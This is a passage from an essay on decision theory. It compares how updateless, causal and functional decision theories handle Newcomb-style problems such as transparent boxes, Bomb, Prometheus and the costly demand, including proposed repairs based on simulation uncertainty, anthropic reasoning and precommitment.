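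Wei Dai, who proposed the first version of UDT, has become less confident in it, and wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track. He thought its supporters might have interested more philosophers if they had presented it as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. One of his puzzles concerns "indexical" values, which depend on which person is *me*. UDT avoids this puzzle by assuming its agents don't have indexical values, but those values matter a great deal for the next repair.

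### You might be the simulation

Another approach keeps CDT and changes what the agent believes about where she is. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that Newcomb's predictor would have to simulate you in such detail that the simulation would be a copy of you. You therefore couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the copy, because both would have the same experiences.

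Suppose a CDT agent sees $1,000,000 in Box B and assigns probability s to being the predictor's simulation. She cares only about how much money the real person gets. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the real box, so the real person gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If she is real, leaving it costs her $1,000.

- Gain from leaving the $1,000: s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

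She leaves it if s is above 0.1%. She hasn't abandoned CDT, because she is choosing by what her act might cause.

In Bomb, the agent's reasoning leads her to take whichever box she expects to take. Suppose the predictor shows the simulation a bomb and a note, and the agent values her life at $10 billion. If she expects to take Right, then both she and the simulation see a bomb, and she is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation, but burn her to death if she is the real person, so she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, the real person almost never sees a bomb. Seeing one makes her almost certain that she is the simulation, so she takes Left.

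The costly demand has the opposite problem. Suppose the creator simulates her before deciding whether to create her, and she cares about the life the real person would have.

If she expects to comply, she is about equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is simulated, complying brings about a life worth $100,000, and if she is real, it costs her $900,000.

- Gain from complying: 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $900,000 = −$400,000

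So she would rather refuse. But if she expects to refuse, the creator will hardly ever make her, so she is about 99% sure she is the simulation. Complying would then cause the creator to make someone who refuses and keeps the whole $1,000,000.

- Gain from complying: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − 0.01 × $900,000 = $981,000

So she would rather comply. Like the customer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, she can't settle on either choice without seeing a reason to switch. If complying meant giving up less than half the value of her life, she would comply whichever choice she expected to make.

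The simulation answer doesn't work for someone who cares only about whoever is choosing, because if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses. It also fails if the predictor bases the prediction on her genes or her face and doesn't run anything she could mistake for herself.

Uncertainty about who you are also doesn't solve every problem involving copies. In one example, two identical programs are in separate rooms, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Each is programmed to maximize only its own money. A program that follows CDT keeps the $1,000, because that pays more whichever of the two it is. Both programs therefore get $1,000, when each would have received $1,000,000 if both had sent the money.

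### What the copies care about

The simulation answer requires a probability that you are the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate such probabilities. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. You wake in one of the rooms. "Halfers" say the chance of heads is still 1/2. "Thirders" say it is 1/3, because two of the three people you might be exist only if the coin landed tails.

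Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision without choosing between the halfer and thirder probabilities. He notes that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows CDT, so you can't tell from people's decisions which probability they accept. His theory uses only the ordinary chance of the coin, the fact that the copies choose alike, and what they care about.

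To see why the last of these matters, suppose each person can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails.

- If they care about everyone's total winnings: 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × 2 × $0.40 = $0.10
- If they care about average winnings: 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × $0.40 = −$0.10

People who care about the total buy the ticket and people who care about the average don't, although they agree about the coin. Armstrong adds that selfishness has at least two versions, which lead to different decisions.

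Armstrong describes his theory as the version of UDT and FDT for problems of this sort, so it doesn't really save CDT. It also creates a difficulty for an agent who updates only on her own existence, because one of his principles is that two problems call for the same decision if identical agents face identical choices with the same utilities and probabilities, however the problems came about.

Suppose Prometheus finds a sleeping woman and will wake her only if he expects her to take one box. If she had known this before she fell asleep, she would have committed herself to one-boxing. Suppose he also creates a woman on the same condition, and she thinks never existing would have been as bad as the sleeper thinks never waking would be. By Armstrong's principle, she should one-box too, although she never had a chance to commit herself. To avoid this conclusion, she must reject the principle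 or deny that the two outcomes can have the same value. Armstrong would presumably want one of these replies, since he says elsewhere that deals made before birth don't bind us.

### Copies that mislead

In the Evil Genie puzzle, which LessWrong users have discussed, a genie lets you choose between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. If it predicted that you would wish for the perfect life, it has already made many copies of you, say nine. The copies think they are receiving the same offer, but they will be miserable whatever they wish for.

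A CDT agent who isn't sure whether she is a copy wishes for the perfect life, because she gets it if she is the original and her wish makes no difference if she is a copy. She then has a 90% chance of being miserable. But if she had wished for the eggs, she would have known that she was the original and regretted missing the perfect life. A UDT agent who cares about her copies wishes for the eggs so that the genie never makes the copies. The simulation answer doesn't help here, because the copies play no part in the prediction.

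*Lucky Omega Problem*, a post on the same forum, describes a case where the simulation answer and UDT disagree in the other direction. A programmer sends an agent to play a game on her behalf against X, a program that Omega picks at random. Omega truthfully tells the agent whether the two programs have the same code, but always tells X that they do. The programmer's illustrative payoffs are as follows:

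| | X cooperates | X doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player doesn't | 3 | 1 |

Against enormous odds, Omega has picked a program identical to the agent, and the agent hears "yes". The agent wants the programmer to do well but doesn't know whether it is the player or X. Cooperating gains the programmer 2 if the agent is X and loses her 1 if it is the player. In the post's analysis, "yes" is strong evidence that the agent is X, since X always hears it and the player almost never does. Even if the agent were equally likely to be either, CDT would recommend cooperating.

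Yet the programmer would have done better to send a program that never cooperates. Omega's choice of X doesn't depend on what she sends, and if X is the cooperative agent, she gets 3 instead of 2. According to the post, a UDT agent therefore doesn't cooperate.

One commenter explains that the two theories use different probabilities. The programmer wants the agent to cooperate if we assume it will hear "yes", but to refuse if we don't. The commenter finds it more natural to use the updated probabilities, because this agent has only just come into existence and "yes" is all it has ever heard.

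The same commenter would probably pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging about a difficult piece of mathematics, but not about 1 + 1 = 2. They identify with the past self who hadn't yet worked out the answer. No past self of yours was ever unsure whether you existed, so on this view you have no reason to leave the second box behind in Prometheus's problem.

### Keeping CDT for acts

The remaining repairs keep CDT as the theory of which act to choose and get the benefits of being predictable from something else. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. He suggests that CDT agents could resist blackmail if they were proud and cooperate with their twins if they cared about other people. His agent still takes both transparent boxes, but Schwarz doesn't mind, because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

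Someone could design a CDT agent for these cases by making her dislike taking the extra box. A dislike worth more than $1,000 would be enough for the transparent boxes, and one worth more than $100 for Prometheus. For Bomb, she would have to prefer burning to death over losing $100.

The drawback is that desires affect what people do even when nobody is making predictions. Suppose a blackmailer who threatens people at random demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. An FDT agent pays, since refusing wouldn't have made the threat less likely. A proud agent refuses and loses $1,000,000. She may think refusing was worth it, but only because the repair changed what counts as doing well.

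MacAskill's alternative in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is to apply causal decision theory (CDT) separately to acts, people and anything else we might want to judge, without changing the agent's desires. On this view, it can be good to be someone who cooperates even though each act of cooperation is a mistake.

On this view, you should take both boxes, save yourself from the bomb and refuse the costly demand, even if having a different disposition before the forecast would have left you better off. MacAskill also mentions a version where the right act is the one that follows the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. The hitchhiker could then pay because a good rule tells her to, but we would no longer judge her act by its own effects.

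A third proposal reads UDT as a theory about commitments. You commit once, as soon as you can, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Supporters consider it almost true by definition that you should make this commitment. If you make it before the predictor makes her forecast, you leave the $1,000 and take Left.

It isn't true by definition, however, because a commitment can come too late to help. Once the predictor has run her simulation, committing yourself to Left can only hurt you, unless you already accept the reasoning of FDT or UDT. Supporters can answer that hardly anyone has forecast our behaviour in enough detail for this to matter. That's true of ordinary life, but Prometheus made his forecast before you could commit yourself to anything. So if a commitment has to benefit you when you make it, you should take both boxes from him and refuse the costly demand.

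### Can we judge acts and agents separately?

These proposals try to reconcile CDT and UDT by using CDT as the theory of acts and something like UDT as the theory of what sort of agent to be. A supporter of UDT might reject this division because of Demski's view that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it.

In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, so smoking is no evidence of having the lesion. A CDT agent who knows this can't believe that the statistics linking smoking to the lesion apply to her. If we tell her that they do and then criticise her choice, we are blaming her for a belief we gave her. To notice this, we have to ask how an agent like her could have ended up in this situation, as well as what she believes and which acts are open to her.

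With transparent boxes, we can put any agent into the problem. Some will see a full box and others an empty one, and all will be right about what they see. A UDT supporter can then say that a decision procedure is good if it does well on average in such problems. On this view, the question of what to do when you see the million is part of the question of which procedure is best, and has no separate answer.

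This argument depends on what we require the agent to know. To make a forecast, the predictor has to consider what the agent would do if she saw a full box, even if the real box will be empty. If this imagined agent can be mistaken about her situation, UDT does better. But if we require her beliefs to be accurate, she knows she may be imaginary, and CDT and EDT agents can take that into account, as they do in the simulation answer. There's a case for each option, and choosing between them is close to choosing a decision theory.

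UDT has a further drawback on this way of testing theories. EDT agents need only their present beliefs, and CDT agents also need to know what causes what. A UDT agent needs a prior, which the problem doesn't specify. So although each problem has a best policy, UDT doesn't supply one procedure that is best in all of them.

Another objection to the truce is that an agent's decisions normally work together. If a CDT agent would pay $4,950 on Monday to stop herself from refusing Omega on Tuesday, her theory recommends both the refusal and the payment to prevent it. It seems odd to call both choices rational and leave the conflict unresolved.

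She can answer that her aims on the two days are different. On Monday she cares about both ways the coin might land, but on Tuesday she wants money in the actual world, where it landed tails. More generally, an agent could decide which facts settle what she cares about and update only on those. If she updates on every fact, she updates in the ordinary way, and if she updates on none, she follows UDT. Someone who cares only about worlds that contain her could take both boxes from Prometheus and still leave the $1,000. The idea is attractive, but nobody has fully worked it out, and it would need to avoid the problems with leaving out worlds where she doesn't exist.

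### The four cases side by side

In this table, the simulation answer assumes that the predictor runs a simulation and that the agent cares about the real person.

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Bomb | Prometheus | Costly demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT without repairs | Leaves $1,000 | Left | One box | Complies |
| Updates only on her existence | Leaves $1,000 | Left | Both | Refuses |
| Averages over worlds that contain her | Leaves $1,000 | Left | Both | Refuses |
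| Starts from a later prior | Leaves $1,000 | Left | Both | Refuses |
| CDT, but she may be a simulation | Leaves $1,000 | Whichever she expects to take | One box, if E is above zero | Can't settle |
| CDT for acts, without special desires | Takes both | Right | Both | Refuses |
| CDT with a commitment made before any forecast that allows it | Leaves $1,000 | Left | Both | Refuses |

No row in the table combines leaving the $1,000 with CDT's answers to the other three cases. UDT's recommendation about Prometheus is fairly easy to change, because you only have to exclude the worlds where you don't exist. That doesn't change its recommendation in Bomb, where you exist whatever the predictor does. You could add a rule against choosing certain death, but if Left held a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, UDT would still recommend taking Left to avoid paying $100.
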